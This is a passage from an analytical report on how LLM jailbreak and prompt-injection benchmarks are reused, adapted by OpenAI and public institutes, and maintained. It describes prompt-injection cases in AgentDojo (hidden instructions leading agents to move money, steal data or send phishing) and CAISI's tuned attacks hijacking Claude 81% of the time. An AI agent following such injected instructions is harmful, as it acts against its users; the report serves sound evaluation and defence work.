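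The definition can also come from the grader. One participant judged outputs with an existing classifier for offensive dialogue, and acknowledged that this meant adopting its definition of toxicity. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely challenged such definitions once they were in a dataset. Writing new prompts doesn't remove the problem. A participant who created a dataset about stigmas kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

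One participant found the prompts in AdvBench redundant in topic and wording. Another said the same of BeaverTails, a large set of unsafe questions that lists more than 100 harmful actions, because he considered many of them rewordings of one another. Souly and colleagues counted 24 prompts about bombs in AdvBench, which supports the first complaint, but these make up less than 5% of the list. If a developer trained a model to refuse those 24 prompts and nothing else changed, its attack success rate could fall by at most about 5 percentage points.

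The participant who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench was an exception because he challenged the test set he had inherited. HarmBench has exactly 100 copyright behaviours, so he apparently dropped the whole category. He and another participant had trouble deciding whether a model that supplies a pop song's lyrics has violated copyright. The attack success rate on copyright was relatively low in Mazeika and colleagues' tests because their grader counts a success only if the protected text appears, so leaving those prompts out would tend to raise his average.

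These interviews are better evidence of why people reuse a test set than of how often they do. Fewer than a third of those invited took part, including only 3 of the 16 from industry, and all participants had a computer science background. The search covered public work on text and left out images, code and security exploits. It also favoured popular datasets, so it would have missed someone who had looked at AdvBench, disliked it and used nothing. The paper came out in April 2026, but some of the interviews are probably much older, since one participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

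### Why a test gets harder to leave out

Suppose a researcher has invented an attack and wants to show that it beats five earlier ones, all with published results on the same 100 prompts. She can compare it with all five by running it on those prompts, but if she writes better prompts, she also has to rerun the earlier attacks, which can take a long time. Mazeika and colleagues report that the GCG attack took 20 minutes to produce one test case on a small model, using a high-end A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 100 prompts take about 33 hours for one attack on one model.

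Suppose a researcher tests a new attack on the old prompts so that she can compare it with five earlier attacks without rerunning them. The next researcher would have to rerun six attacks to make the same comparison on a different set. If he also uses the old prompts, the one after him would have to rerun seven. Each paper that reports results on the old prompts adds to the work of switching, so the pattern can continue even if nobody thinks the prompts are good.

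Readers' expectations probably add to the pressure. A reviewer who has seen AdvBench results in six papers may ask why the seventh has none, and may suspect that the author ran the benchmark and disliked the result. But the participant who wanted a fair comparison did not mention reviewers.

Reusing the old test set may not save much work, however. Mazeika and colleagues showed that two papers' figures may differ because of the token limit alone, so our researcher can't safely copy the five published scores. She would have to rerun the earlier attacks under her own conditions, and using new prompts would then take little more work than using the old ones. The old set is still useful for checking whether her rerun roughly matches the published figures. But much of its advantage depends on readers accepting comparisons that the numbers don't support.

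JailbreakBench partly solves this problem by storing attack prompts, which someone with a new defence can replay instead of spending days generating new ones. Chao and colleagues warn that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because a real attacker would tailor the attack to the defence. The stored prompts also cover only JailbreakBench's own behaviours, so they save time only for researchers who adopt that benchmark. This gives researchers the same kind of reason to keep using JailbreakBench that they had with AdvBench.

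### Do other fields show the same pattern?

If this mechanism is common in machine learning, research should concentrate on a few datasets even when people keep making new ones. Koch, Denton and colleagues tested for this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using Papers with Code records from 2015 to 2020 that covered 133 research tasks, such as recognising faces or classifying images.

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. For example, if a field has four datasets and 40 recorded uses, an even split of ten each gives 0, while a split of 26, 7, 4 and 3 gives 0.60 after a correction for small samples. The median task in the study had a coefficient of 0.60 in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues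 estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 over the period. They also found that researchers kept creating datasets for their own tasks but used the new ones less.

Other studies also find that researchers concentrate on a few datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it covers, more than half of the papers that use a public dataset use at least one of that field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers use the same dataset, KITTI. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in research on recommendation software, where a few datasets dominate and many others get little use.

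This fits the mechanism but does not establish it, because Koch and colleagues counted how often datasets were used and did not ask researchers why they chose them. They suggest a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks gain prestige because they are already successful. They also attribute concentration to the close study a field needs to learn whether a benchmark is any good, and to the fact that some datasets, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are so expensive or private that few institutions can make them.

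A chatbot wrote most of AdvBench's behaviours from 50 examples, so the expense of making data can't explain its popularity. A good grader is harder to produce. Mazeika and colleagues spent several months refining their criteria for a successful attack, and Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human labels. Researchers who want to save time and money therefore have a much better reason to reuse someone else's grader than someone else's prompts.

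Another weakness of the comparison is that the rise in concentration was smaller for tasks in language processing, the field closest to LLM red teaming, and disappeared or reversed under some versions of the statistical model. Language researchers were also more likely to use datasets made for their own task. The records end in 2020, well before AdvBench existed. Koch and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect that a few test sets will dominate red teaming, but weaker reason to expect that the dominance of those sets will keep growing.

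### Whether newer sets displace older ones

This explanation would be weaker if researchers regularly dropped an established set when a better one appeared. They do try to replace established sets. Koch and colleagues mention Fashion-MNIST, an image dataset whose makers thought that the older MNIST was overused and had become too easy. Souly and colleagues made the same kind of complaint about AdvBench. But the creation of a rival does not show that people abandoned the original. A dataset can also lose its place without losing users to a better rival, because its owners can withdraw it. Two of the most-used face recognition datasets in the study had recently been retracted, one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, over serious ethical violations.

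A newer test set can find users quickly despite AdvBench's head start. Two months after the first version of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues named six papers that used its behaviours, and they counted the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 among its early users.

A new test set can gain users more easily than it can replace a rival, though, because a paper can report results on more than one. The papers that Koch and colleagues studied used about 1.8 datasets each on average, and those in the recommender survey used about 2.9. Researchers will tend to add the new set and keep the old, since adding one requires another round of runs, while dropping one means losing comparisons with every paper that reported it.

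Publications from 2026 suggest that the older test sets are still well known. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues include both AdvBench and HarmBench in a comparison of four widely used datasets, two years after the criticisms of AdvBench appeared. Srivastava and colleagues still present HarmBench as the answer to the fragmented tests that came before it. These references indicate recognition but don't measure use, since review papers naturally mention famous datasets whether or not anyone still runs them.

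One of the two participants who took instructions from AdvBench used three graders to judge whether his jailbreaks worked: simple keyword matching, one he had made himself, and StrongREJECT's. The StrongREJECT paper had criticised AdvBench's prompts and offered a better set along with a better grader. He took the grader but kept using prompts from AdvBench.

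## How companies and public bodies adopt a community benchmark

Ten months after StrongREJECT appeared, OpenAI was using it to test its o1 models. OpenAI later used only part of the benchmark, as did the participant who combined StrongREJECT's grader with AdvBench's prompts, but OpenAI kept the StrongREJECT name for another year.

Organisations can adopt a benchmark in three ways, each of which gives it a different kind of authority. A developer can run it on its own model and publish the score. A public body, such as a government institute that tests AI, can build it into its own work. A body that writes standards or guidance can name the benchmark or set rules for using it.

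A published score shows that the developer thought the test worth running and expected readers to recognise its name. It is weak evidence that the test is good, because developers choose which results to report without needing anyone's approval. When a public body runs a test, its staff have to get it working and decide whether it measures what they need to know, and they have no model to sell. A formal standard has the most authority because a recognised body approves it only after a consensus procedure. Guidance is often voluntary and may come from a small group, though it can look much like a standard to a reader.

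### StrongREJECT in OpenAI's system cards

With each major model, OpenAI publishes a *system card* that reports how the company tested the model and what it found. The table shows how StrongREJECT, which OpenAI spells StrongReject, appears across these cards.

| Card | What OpenAI ran | What it reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1, December 2024 | Common attacks from the research literature | Goodness@0.1, in a chart |
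| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Common jailbreak attacks | Share of safe answers, 0.96 to 0.97 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Known jailbreaks inserted into OpenAI's own prompts, with OpenAI's own graders | Share of safe answers in four categories, 0.934 to 0.999 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | The same, now described as "an adaptation" | Share of safe answers |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | The same, minus examples that all its models handled safely | Share of safe answers, 0.850 to 0.976 |
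| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March and April 2026 | A different test, with conversations of several turns | Worst-case defender success rate, in a chart |

OpenAI first changed the score. In the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) used *goodness@0.1*, which measures how safe a model is against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each prompt. Suppose a tester tries 20 techniques on one request and two succeed. The model has answered safely 90% of the time, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because the metric counts only the two most effective techniques. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI switched to the share of all answers that were safe, which would be 90% in this example.

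By August 2025 the test had changed too. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), "StrongReject" means taking a prompt from the company's own safety tests, inserting a known jailbreak, and passing the answer to graders that check it against OpenAI's content policy. The o1 card had included a test much like this one but listed it separately from StrongReject. The new description doesn't mention StrongREJECT's 313 prompts or its grader. OpenAI apparently kept only the idea of combining known jailbreaks with forbidden requests, and perhaps some of the jailbreaks.

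Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much an attacker gains from an answer. OpenAI's graders instead check whether the answer breaks the company's rules, which OpenAI has good reason to want to know.

The results for GPT-4o show why these changes matter. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that the o1 models resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongReject. In August 2025, GPT-4o scored between 0.937 and 0.981 in the four categories, at most 4.8 percentage points behind o3. OpenAI may have made GPT-4o safer between the two reports, since it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. But a plain share of safe answers can never be lower than goodness@0.1 on the same data, so even an unchanged GPT-4o would have looked better under the new score. The new prompts and graders could have moved the result in either direction.

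OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledged the test's source more openly, describing it as an adaptation of the academic one. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, changed the label to "StrongReject filtered". OpenAI had removed the examples on which all its models, even GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated".

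Such a filter can lower a score substantially. A model that gives 20 unsafe answers to 1,000 examples scores 98%. If the tester then drops 800 examples that every model passes, the model has 20 failures in 200 examples and scores 90%. It's also unclear when the filtering began. The filtered table includes an October version of GPT-5 Instant that scored 0.850, and for that model OpenAI refers readers to the November addendum, which doesn't mention a filter.

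The filtered test was still useful to OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, compared with 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant, so it failed about five times as often. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to reflect a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help. OpenAI published these results, which suggests it wasn't interested only in flattering numbers.

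OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) announced a replacement for the filtered StrongReject. The new test came out of the company's red-teaming exercises, and its simulated attackers can adapt and escalate over a conversation. OpenAI reports a large improvement from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking on this test, although the two models had similar scores on the filtered StrongReject (0.959 and 0.975). The new score is a "worst-case defender success rate", which sounds closer to the original goodness@0.1 than to the plain share, but OpenAI doesn't explain which attacks count towards the worst case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the test in the same words.

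### Whether outsiders could check the score

Someone who wanted to check GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 0.975 could download StrongREJECT and run it, but that would be a different test from OpenAI's. To repeat OpenAI's test, they would need the same version of the model and the company's prompts, choice of jailbreaks, graders and list of removed examples.

OpenAI has sometimes made its choices easier to follow. For the o1 card, it used part of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations with automatic ratings for harmful content. OpenAI explained that it took the 200 conversations in each category whose last user message was rated highest. An outsider could rebuild that list without access to the grader.

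OpenAI handled a change to HealthBench, a set of health conversations, more openly. In the GPT-5.5 card, it began adjusting scores for answer length and updated the software that runs the test. It then rescored the older models and published both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. GPT-5.4 had scored 62.6% in its own card seven weeks earlier, and its unadjusted score was now 55.7%. Anyone who compared the two cards without reading the explanation might have thought the model had got worse.

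A benchmark's name can make a company's safety claims more credible to the public even when outsiders can't check the score. Soon after GPT-5 came out, the security firm SPLX published critical findings about its safety. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about them, a spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, which CyberScoop described as an academic benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI had supplied both the prompts and the graders, though a reader would reasonably take this account to mean that outsiders had designed the test.

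SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* says that several groups claimed to have broken GPT-5's safeguards, and also mentions the model's StrongReject results. Their claims are compatible with scores above 0.99, because OpenAI's test measured how often the model resisted known jailbreaks, while these groups could try anything and needed only one success.

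Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this is a general problem. They write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or lets readers judge whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Developers currently decide how much outsiders can check. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to confidential material and to choose their own metrics instead of confirming the ones the company picked. They also want governments to require such audits when they buy AI systems.

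Rival companies can partly check each other's results. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and OpenAI reports that both companies found that reasoning models tended to perform best. Their agreement supports a broad pattern across many tests, but it doesn't confirm any particular StrongReject score.

### Inspect and the public testing institutes

A government institute can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's figures. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart both tested a version of o1 before its release, though OpenAI left their results out of the model's system card. The UK institute later had early access to o3 and o4-mini and examined what they could do in cyberattacks, in chemistry and biology, and without supervision. It also tested an early version of their safeguards.

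In 2024 the institute released Inspect, a framework for evaluating LLMs and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. Inspect is the institute's main contribution to the shared tools, and it went from an institution to the public, the reverse of StrongREJECT's route. The institute tests models from several companies, so it needs to run many different tests in a consistent way. Giving the software away is probably justified because outside researchers can write tests that the institute can use without rebuilding them, and developers can see how the institute collected its results.

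Inspect is mainly a harness, so readers can learn little about what a team tested from the fact that it used Inspect. Two teams could both use it and have no prompts or graders in common. Inspect spreads a common way of running tests, and a benchmark written for it may gain users because it is easy to run.

It is harder to establish who relies on Inspect. Agent Security Index counted 3,209 GitHub stars on 9 November 2026, about a third of garak's total. Government backing evidently hasn't made it the most popular tool, though stars don't measure how many institutes and large developers run their important tests on it. The project is active, and its latest release, 0.3.288, was two days old at the time of the count, so anyone who reports a result from Inspect should give the version, as with garak.

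Public bodies also build on university benchmarks. Government institutes, for example, extended AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's test of attacks on AI agents. Extending a benchmark is stronger support for it than reporting a score in a system card, because the staff who extend it have to study how it works and are likely to find some of its faults.

Sometimes a public body has good reason to avoid a public benchmark. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST tests models on unseen data, starting with models that process both images and text. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so a high score is more convincing. But outsiders can't inspect the questions either, so they couldn't find flaws like the many near-duplicates that Souly and colleagues counted in AdvBench.

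### What the guidance recommends

NIST also writes guidance on how others should run tests. The first public draft of AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. A developer could apply these practices to StrongREJECT, HarmBench or a private test.

The comment period lets experts object to NIST's guidance before it is final, though NIST doesn't have to accept their advice. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, researchers sent NIST their recent findings on the reliability of AI agents. A benchmark in a system card doesn't go through this kind of check. Souly and colleagues had no comparable chance to object before OpenAI published its first adapted StrongReject score.

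Voluntary guidance can become a shared reference. By July 2026, NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, was directing evaluators who wanted advice on testing agents to AI 800-2 and to a protocol from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. NAAIMES's own document is little help with jailbreak benchmarks because it excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also gives no advice on how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. StrongREJECT is an automated benchmark that tests refusals, so a developer who wants rules for running it has to look elsewhere.

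OWASP published its own guidance for red teamers, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, on 20 October 2026. The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers AI agents and whole applications as well as models. In its summary of the manual, OWASP emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes but does not mention a particular tool or benchmark.

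The eight phases look more like a conventional security test than a benchmark run. A prompt set such as HarmBench would be useful mainly in the exploitation phase, when the team carries out its attacks. It would not help the team find which databases a chatbot can reach or repair a weakness afterwards. If companies adopt OWASP's manual, their reports may come to share a structure but contain no scores that readers could compare.

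ISO and the IEC have not yet published TS 42119-7, their planned document on red teaming. A company that claims in 2026 to follow "the ISO standard for AI red teaming" is therefore either mistaken or referring to something else.

### The OECD catalogue as a hard case

The OECD catalogue that lists garak also has an entry for HarmBench, the benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues. The entry describes HarmBench as "a standardised evaluation framework" and credits it with "novel insights". It carries the same disclaimer as garak's entry and also has no use cases, but readers could mistake its wording for an official verdict because it appears on an international organisation's website.

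The OECD's listing of HarmBench is not adoption of any kind if adoption is judged by who would have to act if someone found a serious fault in the benchmark. A developer that had published a score would have to correct or defend it. An institute that relied on the benchmark would have to repeat its tests, and a guidance body that recommended it would need to revise its advice. The OECD could leave its entry as it is, because it never claimed that HarmBench worked.

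A listing in the OECD catalogue may lead to adoption. Suppose a civil servant has to choose a safety test for a government chatbot and finds HarmBench there. If she runs it and makes a good score a condition of the contract, her department has adopted the benchmark, and every company that bids will have to report a result. She may explain her choice by writing that HarmBench appears in the OECD catalogue, which her colleagues could easily mistake for a sign that the OECD had checked it.

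## What outside contributors change

People who rely on a shared tool or benchmark often change it by connecting it to new models, repairing its graders or writing harder tests. The changed version usually keeps the old name, but whether its scores can be compared with earlier ones depends on which part changed. AgentDojo, the ETH Zurich benchmark that government institutes extended, has gone through nearly all of these kinds of change.

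### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how well AI agents resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files or web pages an agent reads for its user. An LLM has no formal way to tell text it should only read from instructions it should follow, so it may do what the attacker wants.

The benchmark has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets one of 97 *user tasks*, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The attacker has one of 27 *injection tasks*, such as getting the agent to send money to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The four environments have 629 cases in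 total.

The grader is ordinary code that checks the agent's output and the environment before and after the run, for example to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use an LLM as the grader because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader. Besides the attack success rate (ASR), they report how many user tasks the agent solves without an attack and how many it solves under attack. These two figures are needed because an agent that does nothing would have an ASR of zero.

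Debenedetti and colleagues wanted others to add to the benchmark. They argued that a fixed set of attacks would soon be of little use, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one known attack. Attacks can also be fragile. In one of their GPT-4o experiments, a single wrong detail in the attack's wording cut its success rate from 45.8% to about 23%.

### Which changes leave old results valid

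| Contribution | What happens to earlier results |
| --- | --- |
| Connector to a new target | They stand, unless an earlier connector was faulty |
| Port to another harness | They stand for the old harness, but may not match the new one |
| Bug fix | They stand only if the bug never affected a score |
| New test items | They stand for the old items, but the overall average changes |
| New attack method | They stand for the old attacks only |
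| New grader | Someone has to grade the old answers again |

Connectors are the safest kind of contribution. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, an outsider added two Gemini models and a new Claude model in version 0.1.22. These additions should not have affected results for GPT-4o. But a faulty connector can make a model look safer or less capable than it is. A later release fixed a problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sometimes returned function names that the software could not send back to it. An agent that fails halfway through can't finish the user's task or the attacker's, so a tester might mistake the failure for resistance to the attack.

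Bug fixes are harder to classify, because a fix can change a target's score even though the target hasn't changed. AgentDojo's grader for one injection task sometimes recorded an attack as failed when the agent had done what the attacker wanted, so fixing the grader could only raise the attack success rate. Another contributor reported several faults in the graders, which the lead author fixed together in version 0.1.21.

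Some faults are in the environment. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that has to pay a bill. The attacker's text replaces the information in the bill, so the agent can't complete the payment even if it resists the attack. Fixing this would make agents look more useful under attack.

Contributors also need a way to check that an edited test is still the same test. Replaying the original solution to see if it still works can wrongly reject a valid edit or accept an invalid one. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) found both errors in a small experiment with 16 cases for each kind of edit. When the edit disabled the usual route to the solution, the replay failed every time, even though another route remained and the task was still valid. The replay worked in every case where the edit expanded the outcome, but none of those tasks was still valid.

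A few new test items can change a benchmark considerably. AgentDojo had 629 cases in its original paper, and *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 for version 1.2.1. All 320 extra cases are in the Workspace environment, which went from 6 injection tasks to 14. AgentDojo pairs each injection task with all 40 Workspace user tasks, so each new one adds 40 cases. Workspace therefore grew from 38% of all cases to 59%.

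Suppose attacks on an agent succeed in 20% of Workspace cases, old and new, and in 50% of the others. The overall attack success rate would be about 39% on the original list and 32% on the longer one, even though the agent is just as easy to hijack as before. Researchers also don't always run the whole list. *Render Before Reading* (2026) also used version 1.2.1 but tested only 130 pairs.

A port can combine several of these changes. Inspect Evals, the community collection of tests for the UK institute's Inspect framework, includes its own version of AgentDojo. Its *AgentDojo* lists results for two models next to those from the original leaderboard, and each comparison uses the same named attack.

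| Model | ASR on the original leaderboard | ASR in the Inspect port |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 47.69% | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.31% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o's rate fell by a third, far more than the port's 1.5-point margin of error can explain. The new harness may be responsible, since Inspect handles the agent's tool calls, and the longer list of cases may also contribute. The leaderboard percentages exactly match 300 successful attacks on GPT-4o and 46 on Claude out of 629 cases, while the suites in the port multiply out to 944 cases. If GPT-4o had behaved just as before on the old cases and resisted every attack on the new ones, its ASR would have been about 32%. The same assumption gives 5% for Claude, well below the 8.5% in the port, so it can't fully explain both models' results. Separating the two causes would require running the original 629 cases in both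 harnesses.

A new grader often takes less work to accommodate, because the tester may be able to keep the old answers. *Continuous Benchmarks*, from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, gives rules for when to do so. If a change doesn't meaningfully affect scores, the team reuses old results. If only the grader has changed, and it runs separately from the agent, they regrade the saved work. If the agent's environment has changed significantly, they rerun the task. On AgentDojo, regrading would work only for testers who had saved the state of the environment as well as the agent's answers. A new attack always requires new runs.

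### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes several days its technical staff spent repairing and extending AgentDojo. They fixed bugs in the existing cases and made the benchmark run in Inspect. They also added injection tasks for three risks it had not covered: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often carried out the new tasks, so the original benchmark had missed some serious weaknesses.

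The target was an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks. On the remaining tasks, which they had kept for the final test, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

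CAISI attributes this increase to the new attacks. The repairs and the new injection tasks don't explain it, and the model did not change between the two measurements. The 11% correctly measured how often the model failed against attacks written before it existed or without it in mind, but it was far too low as an estimate of what a determined attacker could do. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks will tend to have this problem with any model that resists them well, because a low attack success rate can mean either that the model is robust or that nobody has tried hard enough to break it.

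The 81% figure is better read as a lower bound on how often Claude could be hijacked than as a final measurement, since another team might find a stronger attack. The attacks also worked on Workspace tasks the red teamers had not practised on, and CAISI reports that they succeeded in the other three environments too. But 81% does not show that Claude was easier to hijack than GPT-4o, whose leaderboard figure is 47.69%, because GPT-4o faced a general-purpose attack while the institutes designed theirs for Claude. Claude's improvement over its predecessor was also a real, if limited, gain, because many attackers will simply copy what is already public.

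CAISI also tried each attack more than once. Across five injection tasks of varying severity, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every case had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The 80% average therefore suggests that attacks succeed easily in some cases and fail repeatedly in others.

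Most of this work later became part of the shared benchmark. According to *AgentDojo-Inspect*, US AISI's catalogue entry for its fork, AgentDojo's maintainers had merged most of the bug fixes and the new data-theft tasks into the original. The fork also drops some tasks that the institute considered low in quality. The new attacks are not publicly available, according to Inspect Evals, and its version leaves them out. The institutes presumably don't want to give attackers a working method, and developers could train their models to resist published attacks. Anyone who runs the public AgentDojo therefore gets the institutes' corrections but not the new attacks, which changed the result most.

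### Getting a change into garak

Suppose a programmer reads about a new attack and wants garak to include it. According to garak's contribution guide, she should first check that the attack is within the project's scope. An attack that extracts private data probably is, but one that only makes a model say something prejudiced may not be, because garak focuses on security.

She then contacts the maintainers through GitHub or the chat service Discord, so that she has someone to ask for help and doesn't waste time on something they can't use. If she has picked a job from their list for beginners, she leaves a note there so that nobody else starts on it. She forks the code, creates a branch for her change and writes the probe.

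She also has to write tests. The maintainers merge a change only if it passes all of garak's tests, including the new ones. Her code has to follow the project's formatting, and each saved change needs a signed-off message explaining what the change does. In her *pull request*, the proposal to merge her code, she explains why the probe is useful and where any borrowed material came from.

When an outside contributor submits a pull request, the maintainers almost always review it and will probably discuss it with her. They may edit the code themselves. If they don't understand part of it and she doesn't answer their questions, they will find the pull request hard to accept. Once they merge it, her name appears in the project's credits from the next official release.

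None of these steps requires a contributor to work out whether her change affects earlier scores. That fits garak's focus on discovery, but users who compare two releases have to find such effects themselves. In a sample of garak's queue from Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests*, consecutive entries include a spelling correction, a new way for a detector to match text and a report of a crash. The spelling correction could affect scores only if the misspelt word was in a prompt. The new matching rule could change the verdict on every answer it is used to check, while fixing the crash might only allow more runs to finish.

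### What Inspect Evals requires

Inspect Evals is stricter about this, since many of its users want to compare models. According to its *Task Versioning*, every test has a label such as 3-A. Contributors raise the number when a change could make results incomparable, for example by affecting the prompts, dataset or scoring. They change the letter when users have to run the test differently, which by itself doesn't affect scores. Results whose labels differ only in the letter are therefore still comparable.

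Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example from MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions. The change from version 3-A to 4-B raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. If someone had tested GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it, GPT-5 might have scored higher partly because it had more time. Readers can see from the version numbers that the two scores may not be comparable, but not how much the change affected them.

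The process for repairing an existing test is more like garak's. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, contributors should describe the problem publicly, write tests for any substantial change, try the repaired version on a few samples and update the version label if necessary. An LLM reviews each pull request first, and contributors can usually expect a review within a couple of days. They may use AI to write the code, but a person has to review and test it before submission, and contributors have to write their own replies to human reviewers.

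Outsiders could also submit code for entirely new tests until 8 May 2026, when the maintainers stopped accepting it. By then the collection had grown from a few examples in May 2024 to more than 120 evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the maintainers could no longer ensure quality and compatibility in a single package. Thorough checks slowed down every submission, and a change to one evaluation could break another.

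Authors now keep a new evaluation in their own repository and add a short file to the Inspect Evals register. The file points to a specific version of the code, so later changes don't reach the register until someone proposes an update. Automated checks confirm that this version exists and that the evaluation's name doesn't clash with another. Claude then checks whether the evaluation seems able to run, whether its description matches the code and whether the code is dangerous. A human maintainer can overrule Claude's objections.

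The register makes it easier to see which test someone ran, but gives less assurance that the test is good. The maintainers' older standards for scoring and validity are now voluntary. Their technical guide still lists a preference for well-established evaluations from credible organisations and generally rules out an individual's unpublished work, but the register's checks cover neither criterion. An evaluation can therefore appear in the official documentation before anyone but its developers has used it, and readers could mistake the listing for approval, as they could with the OECD's catalogue.

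### Whether more contributors make a better benchmark

When AISI, the UK institute, introduced Inspect Evals, it argued that organisations had been building the same benchmarks separately and that few outsiders reviewed the results. A shared collection can plausibly help with both problems, and the history of AgentDojo supports the argument about review. AgentDojo's graders were carefully designed, yet outsiders found a number of mistakes in them.

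Such mistakes can be large. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined several agent benchmarks. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible. The grader passed an agent on these tasks if it left everything unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed them all. In OSWorld, websites had changed since the benchmark's release, so the grader underestimated performance on one group of tasks by 28%. The OSWorld fault did not exist when the benchmark was released, which is a good argument for continued maintenance.

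These examples don't show that a crowd is necessary, though. A small team can catch the τ-bench problem by running an agent that does nothing. Terminal-Bench's team recommends this check and two others: running an agent that has the solution, which should get full marks, and one that tries to cheat, which should fail. The team also develops software for managing benchmark updates, so it has an interest in persuading people that benchmarks need constant revision. But the checks take little effort and make sense whatever software people use.

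More contributors can also add more weak tests. The US institute removed some AgentDojo tasks from its fork because of their quality, though it isn't clear whether outsiders had written any of them. Duplicates are another risk when many people write tests separately. The Inspect Evals register rejects duplicate names and warns about similar titles, but prompt sets with different names can still contain much the same requests. A near-duplicate injection task in AgentDojo's Workspace would be especially harmful because it would add 40 cases to the average.

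Contributor counts are a poor measure of how many people catch these problems. Ecosyste.ms' *agentdojo* lists 75 pull requests from 13 people as of about August 2025. The lead author opened 39 of them, and the three most active people opened 55. The pull requests averaged only 0.35 comments each. Most may have been simple, or the reviewers may have talked elsewhere, but this gives little reason to assume that the 13 contributors examined each other's work closely.

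Reports of faults came from a wider group. The same figures include 18 issues, also from 13 people, none of whom had opened more than three. In *Two Case Studies of Open Source Software Development*, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) found a similar division in the Apache web server project. Its 15 most active developers had made more than 80% of the code changes, while a much larger group reported problems. Garak has also depended heavily on one person.

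A benchmark can therefore gain a lot when many users look for mistakes, even if only a few people fix them, but it gains less from many new tests if the same few people have to review them. Inspect Evals is the clearest example. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* how they organised contributors into cohorts to cope with growth when the collection had just over 70 evaluations. By the time it passed 120, the maintainers had decided to stop accepting new code.

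Having many contributors is most useful when they contribute attacks, because one success proves that a weakness exists. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest held by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Participants didn't need write access to a shared repository, and their failed attempts didn't damage anyone's benchmark. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests, but its staff still have to decide which successful attacks to include.

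## Who controls a shared benchmark

CAISI's staff can choose which attacks go into their own tests, but most people who rely on a shared benchmark have to accept someone else's choices.

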